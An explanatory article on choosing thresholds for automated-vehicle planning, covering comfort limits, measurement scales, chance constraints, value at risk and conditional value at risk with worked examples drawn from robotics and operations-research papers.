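# Choosing thresholds when graded human preferences become hard constraints

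## What it means to turn a matter of degree into a limit

Many human preferences come in degrees. Most passengers prefer gentle braking to firm braking and firm braking to violent braking, but there is no obvious point at which the ride becomes unacceptable. Software that plans a machine's movements often needs such a point anyway. A threshold is the number that sets it, with behaviour on one side permitted and behaviour on the other forbidden. Law and engineering use many thresholds, such as speed limits. The problem of setting them is acute in automated driving, because a car with no human driver follows whatever numbers its designers wrote down.

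Engineers measure braking in metres per second squared (m/s²). A car braking at 2 m/s² slows by 2 metres per second, about 7 km/h, every second. It can brake at any rate from almost zero to roughly 10 m/s² in an emergency stop, and someone has to decide which of those rates its planning software must not use.

In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) turned comfort into a set of limits for simulated cars. They limited speeding up, braking, sideways acceleration, lengthways jerk and sideways jerk, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes. Ten times per simulated second, the program worked out which commands would keep the car within all five limits, and the car could choose only among those. They tried a looser set of limits matching the extremes of human driving and a tighter set matching the comfort of seated passengers.

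| Limits on the car | Reached its goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 0.5% |
| Looser ("aggressive") | 96.9% | 1.7% |
| Tighter ("normal") | 92.7% | 2.3% |

Rothenhäusler and colleagues point out that the top row is not a fair benchmark, since the cars without limits owed their good record partly to swerves and jolts that no human driver would produce. The difference between the lower two rows is harder to dismiss, because both sets of limits describe driving that people actually do. The limits were chosen for comfort, but moving from one set to the other lowered goal completion by about four points and raised collisions.

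### The planning problem

The standard way to write the problem is:

minimise f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ γ

Here x is a plan, such as a trajectory (a path and the speed at each point along it). The objective f is the quantity the planner tries to minimize, such as travel time. The function g measures a property of the plan, such as its hardest braking, and γ is the threshold. The constraint g(x) ≤ γ is hard if a plan must meet it however much breaking it would lower f. Plans that meet every constraint are feasible, and the planner picks the feasible plan with the lowest f.

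Suppose the limit γ is 2.0 m/s² and the planner has three candidates. One peaks at 1.2 m/s² and takes 64 seconds, one peaks at 1.9 and takes 61, and one peaks at 2.1 and takes 58. The planner picks the 61-second plan. It rejects the fastest plan for exceeding the limit by only 0.1, and it ignores how far the gentlest plan stays below the limit. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, considers it an advantage to ignore differences below the limit, because once plans are good enough on an important requirement, less important ones can decide between them.

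Sometimes no plan satisfies every constraint. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s, 25 metres from a person lying in the road, with no room to steer around them. To stop in time, it must brake at 15² / (2 × 25) = 4.5 m/s². If its braking limit is 2.0 m/s², it cannot both respect the limit and avoid the person. The planner then needs a measure of how badly each plan fails, which a yes-or-no rule doesn't provide. A violation score is zero when a plan complies and grows with the size of the breach. The simplest version is the excess over the threshold, which is 2.5 m/s² for the plan that stops in time. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) requires every formal driving rule to determine both whether a car broke it and by how much. It defines violation scores for 19 rules, from avoiding collisions to keeping to the middle of the lane.

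### Scale, threshold and uncertainty

Setting a limit involves three choices that are easy to run together.

One choice in setting a limit is the scale, or what to measure. Chang and colleagues give two ways to score a car that drives too close to others: the worst single shortfall in distance, or the sum of all the shortfalls along the way. A car that is slightly too close for a long time scores better than one that comes very close once under the first method, but can score worse under the second, even though the required distance is the same. Measuring comfort raises the same difficulty. Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, had 36 people ride in an automated car that slowed down in different ways. Two of the braking profiles had the same peak, 1.0 m/s², so a limit on peak braking would allow both or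 neither. One built up to the peak in a single step and the other in two, as a chauffeur does by coasting before touching the brake. More people named the two-step version as their favourite, although participants seemed to prefer the single step for a full stop at a stop sign.

The next choice is where on the scale to put the threshold. *StyleDrive* (2025), a set of tests for automated driving, keeps the same scale for each driving style but tightens its limits on acceleration and jerk by 20% for a cautious style and loosens them by 20% for an aggressive one. A scale can also have a threshold built into it. Wongpiromsarn scores discomfort as the square of the amount by which braking exceeds a comfortable rate. In the worked example that rate is 1 m/s², so braking at 4.5 m/s² scores 3.5², or 12.25. A designer who requires a score of zero is therefore still using a threshold of 1 m/s².

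A planner can set how hard to brake, but it cannot determine in advance whether a pedestrian will step off the pavement. The same plan may lead to no collision or to a bad one, so its violation score is a probability distribution. Designers must choose how to reduce that distribution to one number, such as the average or the worst case, before comparing it with γ. Wongpiromsarn's formalism separates this choice from the threshold and allows a different choice for each rule. Two designers who use the same scale and the same γ can therefore forbid different plans if one uses the average and the other uses the worst case.

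### What a comfort rating can support

If the aim is comfort, the obvious approach is to ask people to rate how comfortable they were and set a threshold on their ratings. How well this works depends on what the numbers mean.

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) introduced the distinctions between scales that most textbooks still use. On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order. A ride rated 4 is more comfortable than a ride rated 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may be larger or smaller than the step from 4 to 5. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts. A ratio scale also has a true zero. Braking in m/s² is measured on a ratio scale, so "20% stricter" has a clear meaning for a braking limit but not for a comfort rating.

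The distinction matters most for averages. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) illustrates this with the hardness of minerals, and the same figures work for comfort. If three riders rate one braking style 2, 3 and 4, and another 3, 3 and 3, both styles average 3. But if the ratings give only an order, any increasing set of labels is as good as 1 to 5. With the labels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the first style has the higher average, 4.7 to 4. With 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, the second does, 10 to 7.7. A limit such as "the average rating must be at least 3.5" therefore depends on an assumption about the gaps between ratings, while "nine riders in ten must give at least a 4" needs only the order, so relabelling the ratings doesn't change which styles meet it.

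Some measurements give reason for caution about those gaps. In *Driver Behavior Estimation at Signalized Intersections Using a Physics-Constrained Decision-Conditioned Autoregressive Transformer* (Khoshkdahan, Laskov and Vinel, 2026), thirty people drove towards a traffic light that turned yellow and rated each stop from 5 (very comfortable) to 1 (very stressful). The paper estimates the peak braking at which each rating gives way to the next: 4.07, 5.15, 7.54 and 9.11 m/s². A rating of 4 covers a band about 1.1 m/s² wide and a rating of 3 covers one more than twice as wide, so one point of comfort does not correspond to a fixed amount of braking. This does not prove that the ratings are unequal steps in *felt* comfort, since discomfort need not grow in proportion to braking. The four figures would also make poor limits for an automated car, because they come from people who were braking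 themselves. The calculation also weights each rating by how often it occurred, so a different mix of gentle and hard stops would have moved the boundaries.

Still, a ban on averaging would be too strict. Stevens thought it "would probably serve no good purpose", because averages of ordinal data often lead to useful results. Larroulet Philippi argues that many real scales lie between ordinal and interval. A researcher may not know that the gaps between points on a scale are equal but may be confident that none is three times as large as another, which is enough to rule out relabellings that make the gaps very unequal.

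Rankings alone give a designer less information for setting a limit. In *Analysis of the Motion Sickness and the Lack of Comfort* (2022), four passengers ranked three drivers by how uncomfortable they had felt with each. The ranking shows which driver was worst, but not whether that driver was unacceptable or whether all three were.

### Why the line is partly arbitrary

Under the limit of 2.0 m/s², the planner may use 2.00 but not 2.01, though no passenger could feel the difference. Psychologists call the smallest change people can detect the just-noticeable difference. *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator* (Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier flight-simulator experiment that put it at 0.13 m/s² for accelerations peaking at 2.0 m/s², thirteen times the gap between 2.00 and 2.01. *Can you feel the difference* (Müller,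 Hajek and colleagues, 2013) reports about 0.1 m/s² for 16 subjects in a real car. Even that may be too small because, as Lilljebjörn and colleagues explain, the procedure converges on the difference at which people answer correctly half the time, which they could achieve by guessing between the two possible answers. The car test and Lilljebjörn and colleagues' own truck-simulator test concerned pulling away, not braking, but this hardly matters here because the just-noticeable difference is so much larger than 0.01 m/s².

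Anyone can feel the difference between braking at 2 m/s² and at 6 m/s², but the two are connected by a series of steps too small to feel. Such series give rise to the sorites paradox, named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding one grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, so it appears to follow that no amount of sand is a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) lists three ingredients: a series of cases in order, neighbours that differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first case and false of the last. "Comfortable" fits, with braking rates in steps of 0.01 m/s² as the series. The first rate is comfortable and the last is not, so there must be a last comfortable rate, yet no rate looks like a candidate. The epistemic theory holds that a sharp boundary exists but we cannot know where it is. Most rival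 theories hold that nothing determines whether the word applies in borderline cases. One of them, supervaluationism, calls a statement true only if it holds on every reasonable way of making the vague word precise. On either view, research cannot give someone choosing a threshold the exact number, because that number is either unknowable or nonexistent.

Research can show that an acceleration of 1 m/s² is comfortable for most people and 9 m/s² is not, and it can narrow the band in between, but the choice of a limit within that band is arbitrary. Some preferences may also have a natural threshold, where a person's response changes abruptly. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests a controller on invented passengers, including "Bob", whose satisfaction falls steadily as acceleration and motion sickness increase, and "Zoey", who has such a threshold for motion sickness.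 A designer can look for the threshold of a passenger like Zoey and set the limit there, but has to choose a limit for one like Bob. Because these profiles are invented, they are not evidence of how many real passengers resemble either one.

### Why engineers draw it anyway

A sharp line can be enforced. The philosopher Timothy Williamson (2016) imagines a local council that charges someone with dumping a heap of sand in a public place. The accused replies that it was not a heap, and a large fine may depend on the meaning of a vague word. A rule against dumping more than 50 kilograms would leave much less to argue about.

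A limit can also be checked. Two inspectors who disagree about whether a recorded drive was "comfortable" can still agree on whether the car's acceleration exceeded 2.0 m/s². Rothenhäusler and colleagues could report the share of driving time that broke their limits only because the limits were numbers. Limits make decisions easier to explain, too. Wongpiromsarn suggests that a company could justify a car's choice to a regulator by naming the rule and the threshold that ruled out the alternative.

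Turning a matter of degree into a fixed limit makes decisions more rigid. Among the drivers Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied, the braking limit for stopping at a yellow light varied with distance. Drivers switched from stopping to driving on when a stop would have required braking at about 3 to 4 m/s² if they were far from the light, and about 2 to 3 m/s² if they were close. A single limit for both situations would be easier to audit than the drivers' varying limits, but it would sometimes lead to a different decision.

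### Four ways to use a threshold

A planner can treat a threshold as a hard limit, which rules out any breach, or as a soft one, which penalizes breaches without forbidding them. *Safe and Efficient Lane-Changing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) offers both options for the same limits on sideways acceleration, jerk and path curvature. In the soft version, the penalty grows with the square of the excess.

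Four positions on this recur in the literature:

- A chance constraint lets a plan risk crossing the threshold, provided that the probability of crossing stays below a small tolerated level.
- A limit on conditional value at risk applies to the average of the worst outcomes, so it also takes account of how bad a crossing would be.
- A soft penalty puts a price on each unit of violation and lets the planner pay it when the gain elsewhere is large enough.
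- A lexicographic order ranks the requirements, so that a lower one counts only when all the higher ones are tied; rulebooks loosen this by leaving some requirements unranked against each other.

Choosing among the four matters only if they lead a car to do different things in the same situation. All four also need numbers, which might come from what passengers can feel, how people usually drive or accident statistics, but it is not obvious that any of these can supply them. If people disagree about where the limit belongs, someone has to decide how to get one number from their answers.

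## Limiting how often the line is crossed: chance constraints

A car overtaking a pedestrian cannot know exactly how much room it will leave, because the pedestrian may drift or stumble. If the planner had to guarantee 1 metre of clearance whatever the pedestrian did, it would often have no acceptable plan at all. A chance constraint asks for less. The car may end up closer than a metre, but the probability of that must be small:

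Pr(cost > γ) ≤ δ

The cost can be anything the plan leaves uncertain, such as how hard the car will have to brake or how far its clearance will fall short. The threshold is γ, and δ is the tolerated probability of crossing it.

The best argument for this formulation is that people only have to say which outcomes are on the wrong side of the line. They do not have to decide how much worse a 0.5 m gap is than a 0.9 m gap, or how many seconds of travel time a near miss is worth. An ordinal scale is therefore enough, for the same reason that relabelling comfort ratings does not affect the rule "nine riders in ten must give at least a 4".

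Chance constraints are also easy to state and, if δ is not too small, easy to audit. Suppose a company promises that at most one ride in a hundred will involve braking harder than 2 m/s². An inspector who checks 299 randomly chosen rides and finds no breach can accept the promise with 95% confidence. If δ were one in ten million, the same test would take about 30 million rides, so the inspector would have to examine the company's model of the risk instead of counting breaches.

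Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* that a large penalty for failure gives no such assurance. A planner that weighs the penalty against other goals may still accept a high probability of failure if doing so advances those goals enough.

Value at risk (VaR) expresses the same requirement in units of cost. The VaR at level α is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least α. If the 99% VaR of a plan's braking is 1.8 m/s², the car will brake at 1.8 m/s² or less in at least 99% of cases, so it will also stay within a limit of 2.0 m/s² in at least 99% of cases. In general, VaR is at most γ exactly when Pr(cost > γ) is at most 1 − α, so a limit on VaR is a chance constraint with δ = 1 − α.

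### From heating oil to flight paths

*Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972) traces the method to a planning model for heating oil at Standard Oil of New Jersey. Demand depended on the weather, which the first version of the model treated as an opponent trying to do the company as much harm as possible. The model's designers decided that this "clairvoyant malevolence" described weather poorly. The company's policy was to supply everyone, but some cold spells would raise demand beyond what it could deliver, and it had already failed to meet demand several times. The designers wanted to write the policy as a rule that would hold almost all the time.

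Charnes and Cooper (1959) presented the general method in *Chance-Constrained Programming*. Blackmore, Ono and Williams (2011) applied it to planning a vehicle's path to a goal in *Chance-Constrained Optimal Path Planning With Obstacles*. Their planner keeps the probability of hitting an obstacle or leaving a permitted region below a number that the operator chooses.

Ono and colleagues show why such a number is needed with the example of a small personal aircraft flying from Provincetown to Bedford in Massachusetts, past a storm and a no-fly zone. The shortest route runs along the edge of both, so even a slight gust could push the aircraft into one of them. Flying farther away makes the trip longer and reduces the risk but can't eliminate it, because a stronger gust is always possible. The passengers have to accept some risk, and they specify how much by choosing δ.

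### Turning a probability into a distance

A planner cannot easily search over probabilities, so it helps to turn a chance constraint into an ordinary one. Charnes and Cooper (1963) showed in *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* that this is possible under certain conditions. The simplest case assumes that errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

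Suppose a car must leave a pedestrian 1.0 m of clearance. The planner aims for a clearance of d, and the actual clearance is d + e, where e is the prediction error. Let e be normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.3 m. The car comes too close when e is less than 1.0 − d, so the constraint is:

Pr(e < 1.0 − d) ≤ δ

Let z be the number of standard deviations below the mean at which a normal variable has a probability of exactly δ of being lower still. The constraint holds when 1.0 − d is at least z standard deviations below zero, which gives:

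d ≥ 1.0 + 0.3z

The constraint no longer contains anything random. The planner aims for the required 1 m of clearance plus a safety margin of 0.3z m. The planned clearance is 1.70 m for δ = 0.01 (where z is 2.33), 1.93 m for δ = 0.001, and 2.56 m for δ = 10⁻⁷.

Going from one failure in a hundred to one in ten million therefore requires only 86 cm more clearance. This increase is suspiciously small, and it depends on the normal distribution's thin tails, which make large errors extremely rare. The table compares the normal distribution with Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails, scaled to the same standard deviation. The last column gives a clearance sufficient for *any* distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3 m.

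| Tolerated probability δ | Normal errors | Heavier-tailed errors | Any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.70 m | 1.79 m | 3.98 m |
| 0.001 | 1.93 m | 2.77 m | 10.5 m |
| 10⁻⁷ | 2.56 m | 39.6 m | 950 m |

The choice between the two bell curves changes the answer by 9 cm at δ = 0.01 and by 37 m at δ = 10⁻⁷. The errors that matter at 10⁻⁷ are so rare that a designer will hardly ever have the data to tell which curve is right.

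A wrong standard deviation causes similar errors. If σ is really 0.45 m, a car that plans for 1.70 m will come too close about 6% of the time instead of 1%. A car that plans for 2.56 m will do so about once in 3,800 passes instead of once in ten million.

*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) tests what happens when a planner's uncertainty estimates are wrong. In its simulations, a small wheeled robot drove down a corridor full of pedestrians, with a tolerated collision probability of 5% at each time step. In the densest crowd, when the uncertainty estimates for both the robot's position and the pedestrians' movements were too low, the robot's average predicted risk was 0.09%, but it was within collision distance of someone in 4.8% of time steps.

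The obvious remedy is to assume more uncertainty than the data suggest. When Serfling and colleagues assumed more uncertainty about the pedestrians' movements alone, the robot reached its goal in 95% of runs, up from 88%, although successful trips took about ten seconds longer. When they also assumed more uncertainty about the robot's position, its success rate fell to 67% and it moved faster.

They attribute this to "probability dilution". In the clearance formula, a larger σ always means a larger margin because everything closer than 1.0 m counts as a failure, but a collision happens only if the person is in one small area. Suppose a robot drives straight at the spot where it expects a person to be, and a collision means coming within 0.8 m. If the person's position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m in each direction, the calculated collision probability is 97%. If the standard deviation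 is 3 m, the probability is spread so thinly that only 3.5% falls within the collision area, and the plan passes a 5% limit.

Another response is to stop relying on a single distribution. *U-OBCA* (2026), a collision-avoidance method for vehicles, uses a "distributionally robust" chance constraint, which must hold for every distribution sufficiently close to the estimated one. The designer then has to decide how close counts. The last column of the table shows how large the downside of a very cautious choice can be.

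### One moment or the whole plan

So far δ has applied to a single moment, but a plan covers many. If the car must keep its distance at all 20 steps of a plan, and each step has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure could be as high as 20%. Charnes and colleagues distinguish individual chance constraints, which apply to each requirement separately, from joint ones, which limit the probability that at least one requirement is violated.

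VaR has the same weakness. Wongpiromsarn notes that it is not subadditive, so the VaR of two costs together can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose a car passes two pedestrians and has an independent 0.9% chance of hitting each. If a collision costs 1 and anything else costs 0, the 99% VaR for each pedestrian is 0. The chance of hitting at least one of them is 1.8%, so the 99% VaR for the pair is 1.

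Planners often enforce a joint constraint with Boole's inequality, which states that the probability of at least one failure is no greater than the sum of the separate probabilities. To keep the probability of any failure over 20 steps at or below 0.01, a planner can allow each step a failure probability of 0.01 / 20 = 0.0005. For a normal distribution, this gives z = 3.29 and raises the planned clearance from 1.70 m to 1.99 m.

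This is safe but can be overly cautious, because the sum counts overlapping failures more than once. If the errors at the 20 steps were independent, there would be little overlap and 1.99 m would be almost exactly right. But a pedestrian who is further into the road than expected at one step will probably still be there at the next. In the extreme case, where the error is identical at every step, the plan fails at either every step or none, and 1.70 m would be enough.

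An even split also gives part of the allowance to steps with little risk. If the car is near the pedestrian for only 4 of the 20 steps and the risk at the others is negligible, each of the 4 can have 0.0025, which reduces the clearance to 1.84 m. Ono and colleagues built their planner around this idea, which they call risk allocation. The planner chooses the route and the division of δ together.

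*A Probabilistic Particle-Control Approximation of Chance-Constrained Stochastic Predictive Control* (Blackmore, Ono and colleagues, 2010) instead represents uncertainty by a set of sampled futures. Counting the futures in which a plan fails at any point handles the overlap correctly, but it takes a lot of computing. It also suits only moderate values of δ, since at δ = 10⁻⁷ ten million samples would contain only one failure on average.

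### Two lorries at a crossing

Börve, Murgovski and Laine (2025), in *Tight Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Optimal Control*, compared several of these options in simulated driving. Two articulated lorries, one of them automated, approach a crossing with no right-of-way rules. Each is 15 m away and travelling at 20 km/h. The driver of the other lorry either brakes or keeps going, with even odds at the start, and can choose again at each step. The automated lorry plans seven 0.7-second steps ahead and must keep about 0.6 m from the other vehicle. The tolerated probability of coming closer is 5%.

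| What the planner had to guard against | Crossed first without a breach | Breached the 0.6 m margin |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible behaviour | 0% | 0% |
| More than 5% risk at any step | 50.0% | 4.9% |
| More than 5% risk over the whole plan | 47.6% | 1.7% |

In 10,000 simulated crossings, the lorry never went first when its planner guarded against everything. It went first about half the time when the planner allowed a 5% risk. Börve and colleagues also tried applying the 5% limit separately at each point where the other driver could make a decision. The lorry again never went first, because this planner didn't account for how unlikely some of those points were.

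The results also show that Boole's inequality can overstate the risk, in this case by a factor of about three. The whole-plan version limits the sum of the risks at all the steps, and that sum came to almost exactly the permitted 5%. But only 1.7% of the simulated crossings contained a breach. The sum was higher because it counted every breached step, and each of those crossings had about three.

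In this test the planner knew the true probabilities of the other driver's choices, but in a second test, a lane change in dense traffic, it had to learn them from data. The chance-constrained planners completed 77% to 81% of the lane changes, compared with 69% for the planner that guarded against everything, and none of them collided in 100 runs. A hundred runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of nearly 3%. Börve and colleagues also acknowledge that the probabilistic guarantees no longer hold once the model of the driver is learned.

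### When no plan is good enough

Suppose the road allows at most 1.8 m between the car and the pedestrian. With δ = 0.01 the car needs 1.70 m, so it can overtake, but with δ = 0.001 it needs 1.93 m and has to stay behind for as long as the pedestrian remains equally hard to predict. Robotics researchers call this the "frozen robot" problem.

Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024), in *RACP*, present chance constraints as a partial remedy for freezing, because planners that guard against every possibility freeze more easily. To avoid committing too early, their planner also plans a short opening stretch that is acceptable whatever another driver intends, followed by a separate continuation for each intention. In simulated overtaking from 30 different starting positions, it took 3.8 seconds on average and never collided. A planner that needed one trajectory to suit every intention never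 completed the manoeuvre, and one that considered only the most likely intention was slightly faster but sometimes crashed.

Even so, their planner can fail to find a trajectory within the limit. In a simulated T-junction, this sometimes happened when the shared opening stretch lasted 2 seconds or less. The planner then took the least risky trajectory that the car could physically drive. This is a sensible fallback, but it means that δ stops restricting the car when the risk is highest. The fallback rule has to protect people then, and a designer has to justify it separately.

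Mustafa and colleagues set their limit at 5% because they found that it balanced safety and efficiency well. Börve and colleagues list their 5% among settings tuned for desirable performance, and Serfling and colleagues took theirs from the convention of using an interval of two standard deviations. None of them derived the figure from the risk that people are willing to accept. The 5% also limits a different quantity in each paper, so a δ means little without the event and the period it covers. For Serfling and colleagues it is the probability of a collision at one time step, and for Börve and colleagues the probability of coming closer than 0.6 m. Mustafa and colleagues multiply the probability of a collision by its severity, so their 5% is not a probability.

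### A near miss and a crash count the same

The main objection to chance constraints is that they ignore how far the line is crossed. Suppose one plan has a 1.1% chance of leaving a pedestrian 0.95 m of clearance instead of the required 1 m, and another has a 0.9% chance of hitting the pedestrian. With δ = 0.01, the planner must reject the first plan and may choose the second. Almost nobody would agree with that choice. It follows from requiring only a yes-or-no judgement at the line, which is also the formulation's main attraction.

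*Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* calls chance constraints "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". It compares them with models that include the cost of putting things right after a bad outcome. In the heating-oil case, for example, somebody had to take emergency measures when Standard Oil ran short, but a limit on how often that happened took no account of what each emergency cost.

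Optimization makes the problem worse. Ono and colleagues observe that the optimal plan usually runs right up against its constraints, so a planner tends to use the risk it is allowed. At the lorries' crossing, the version with a 5% limit per step breached the margin in 4.9% of runs. A planner that has used up its allowance also won't favour small breaches over large ones unless something else in the objective penalizes large ones more.

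Defenders can reply that nothing restricts a designer to one threshold. The flight plan that Ono and colleagues describe has two chance constraints, allowing a 1% chance of missing the trip's goals but only a 0.0001% chance of entering the storm or the no-fly zone. The same can be done on a single scale:

- less than 1.0 m of clearance with a probability of at most 0.01
- less than 0.5 m with a probability of at most 0.0001
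- contact with a probability of at most 10⁻⁷

This would rule out the plan with a 0.9% chance of hitting the pedestrian. In general, the effect of the extra limits depends on the tail of the error distribution. With normal errors and σ = 0.3 m, the three limits require planned clearances of 1.70 m, 1.62 m and 1.56 m, so meeting the first also meets the other two. With the heavier-tailed errors, they require 1.79 m, 4.35 m and 38.6 m, so the limit on contact alone determines the clearance. The extra limits therefore matter most when severe outcomes are more common than we would expect from ordinary errors, for instance because a pedestrian occasionally trips into the road.

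Using several thresholds answers the crudest version of the objection, but each one adds a γ and a δ that someone has to choose and justify. Outcomes between two thresholds still count the same, so a gap of 0.45 m counts as no better than a gap of 0.05 m. A designer who wants every centimetre to matter needs a measure that accounts for the size of the breach, such as conditional value at risk, and must then specify how much worse one breach is than another.

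## Limiting the average of the worst outcomes: conditional value at risk

Suppose a planner must choose between two manoeuvres, and braking harder than 3 m/s² counts as a breach. Both manoeuvres brake at 2 m/s² in 99% of cases. In the other 1%, manoeuvre A brakes at 4 m/s² and manoeuvre B brakes at 9 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. Both have a 1% probability of a breach, so a chance constraint either allows both or rules out both.

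Limiting the average braking hardly helps, because the averages are nearly the same, at 2.02 and 2.07 m/s². Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, likewise point out that software that learns to cross junctions without traffic lights can do well on average and still have too high a chance of disaster. Limiting the worst case gives rare events too much weight, because a one-in-a-billion chance of braking at 9 m/s² would count as much as a 1% chance.

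Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, so it lies between the overall average and the worst case. With α = 0.95, the worst 5% of outcomes for A are the 1% at 4 m/s² and another 4% at 2 m/s², so the CVaR is (1 × 4 + 4 × 2) / 5 = 2.4 m/s².

| Measure | Manoeuvre A | Manoeuvre B |
|---|---|---|
| Average braking | 2.02 | 2.07 |
| Probability of exceeding 3 m/s² | 1% | 1% |
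| CVaR at α = 0.95 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| CVaR at α = 0.99 | 4 | 9 |

If the CVaR must be at most 3 m/s², only A passes at α = 0.95. At α = 0.99, the worst 1% contains only the hard stops, and both fail.

### The formula

Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave a formula that made CVaR practical to compute:

CVaR_α(f) = inf over β of { β + E[(f − β)⁺] / (1 − α) }

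Here f is the uncertain cost and β is a trial value. The term (f − β)⁺ is the amount by which the cost exceeds β, or zero if it doesn't. E is the average of that excess over all outcomes, and dividing by 1 − α spreads it over the worst outcomes alone. The "inf" means the lowest result over all values of β. For manoeuvre A at α = 0.95, β = 2 gives 2 + (0.01 × 2) / 0.05 = 2.4. Setting β = 3 gives 3.2 and β = 1 gives 21.4, so the lowest result is 2.4.

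The best β is the value at risk (VaR), the cost that the plan stays within with probability α. Raising β slightly increases the first term by the same amount and reduces the second in proportion to the share of outcomes above β. The sum of the two terms falls as long as that share is larger than 1 − α, and stops falling when β reaches the VaR.

CVaR is in general a weighted average of the VaR and the costs beyond it, as *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (2002) explains. For manoeuvre A, whose 95% VaR is 2 m/s², the weights are 80% on 2 and 20% on 4. Many papers define CVaR more simply as the average of the costs beyond the VaR. That works for smooth distributions but not for A, where it would give 4 because only the stops at 4 m/s² lie beyond the VaR.

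Planners usually estimate CVaR from samples. The method in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) samples possible futures, calculates how far the car falls short of a safe distance in each, and averages the largest shortfalls.

### Why a CVaR limit also limits the probability

CVaR is never lower than VaR, because it averages costs that are all at least as high as the VaR. So if a plan's CVaR is at most γ, its VaR is too, and the plan satisfies the chance constraint with δ = 1 − α. The reverse does not hold, since both manoeuvres stay within 3 m/s² in 99% of cases but fail the CVaR limit at α = 0.99.

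Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, reach the same result by a route that explains where the formula comes from. Score each outcome 1 if it breaches the limit and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a breach is the average of this score, which jumps from 0 to 1 at γ. Now replace the jump with a ramp that starts from 0 at some lower cost β, reaches 1 at γ and keeps rising. The ramp is never below the original score, so its average is at least the probability of a breach. Requiring that average to be at most 1 − α gives:

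E[(f − β)⁺] / (γ − β) ≤ 1 − α

Rearranging gives β + E[(f − β)⁺] / (1 − α) ≤ γ, and choosing the β that minimises the left-hand side turns this into CVaR ≤ γ. Nemirovski and Shapiro show that among convex curves (those that never bend downwards), ramps give the tightest bound of this kind.

If the cost is convex in the plan, any weighted average of two plans that meet a CVaR limit also meets it, which makes the search easier. A chance constraint can permit two separate groups of plans and nothing in between. CVaR's advantage shrinks when a car has to avoid an obstacle, because the car can pass on the left or the right but not through the middle.

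A CVaR limit is more cautious than the matching chance constraint. *Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (Ren, Ahn and Kamgarpour, 2025) gives the safety margins for normally distributed errors. With δ = 0.01, the chance constraint needs a margin of 2.33 standard deviations and the CVaR limit needs 2.67. For Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, the margins are 2.62 and 4.04. The CVaR margin therefore grows much more than the chance constraint's when large errors are more common. In the paper's tests on recorded traffic, the CVaR planner was more conservative and its violations were smaller.

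### Coherence

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties that a measure of financial risk should have and calls measures with all four "coherent". *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) explains these properties with an imaginary Robot Certification Agency, where the measure of risk is the amount of money owners must deposit to cover any costs their robots may incur.

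- Monotonicity: if one robot never costs less than another, its deposit is at least as large.
- Translation invariance: a certain extra cost of $100 raises the deposit by $100.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every possible cost doubles the deposit.
- Subadditivity: the deposit for two robots together is no larger than the sum of their separate deposits.

VaR lacks subadditivity because two risks can each be rare enough to ignore even when their combined risk is not, as in the earlier case of a car with a 0.9% chance of hitting each of two pedestrians. The 99% CVaR there is 0.9 for each pedestrian and 1.01 for the pair, well below the sum of 1.8. With VaR, a company could divide a journey that looks risky into legs that each look free of risk.

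CVaR cannot fail in this way. Over the worst 1% of outcomes for two costs combined, neither cost can average more than it does over its own worst 1%, so the combined CVaR cannot exceed the sum of their separate CVaRs.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Subadditivity re–examined*, a finance paper, concludes from theory and simulations that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, so coherence alone is no reason to adopt a more complicated measure. But collision costs are almost always zero and occasionally very large, which is the pattern that made VaR violate subadditivity in the two-pedestrian example.

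Majumdar and Pavone argue that robots should use coherent measures, and they add two axioms. Diversification should earn no discount when costs always rise and fall together, and two robots with the same distribution of costs should need the same deposit. They argue that a robot using other measures may choose a dangerous plan. For example, one plan costs 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and another costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion with the same probabilities. At α = 0.7 the VaRs are 2 and 1.99, so a robot that minimizes VaR picks the second plan, despite its 20% chance of costing ten billion.

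No measure that satisfies all six axioms can make that choice. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem that every such measure is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels. Since no CVaR is below the average cost, the second plan's risk must be at least two billion. CVaR is not the only measure that satisfies the axioms, since the average and the worst case do too.

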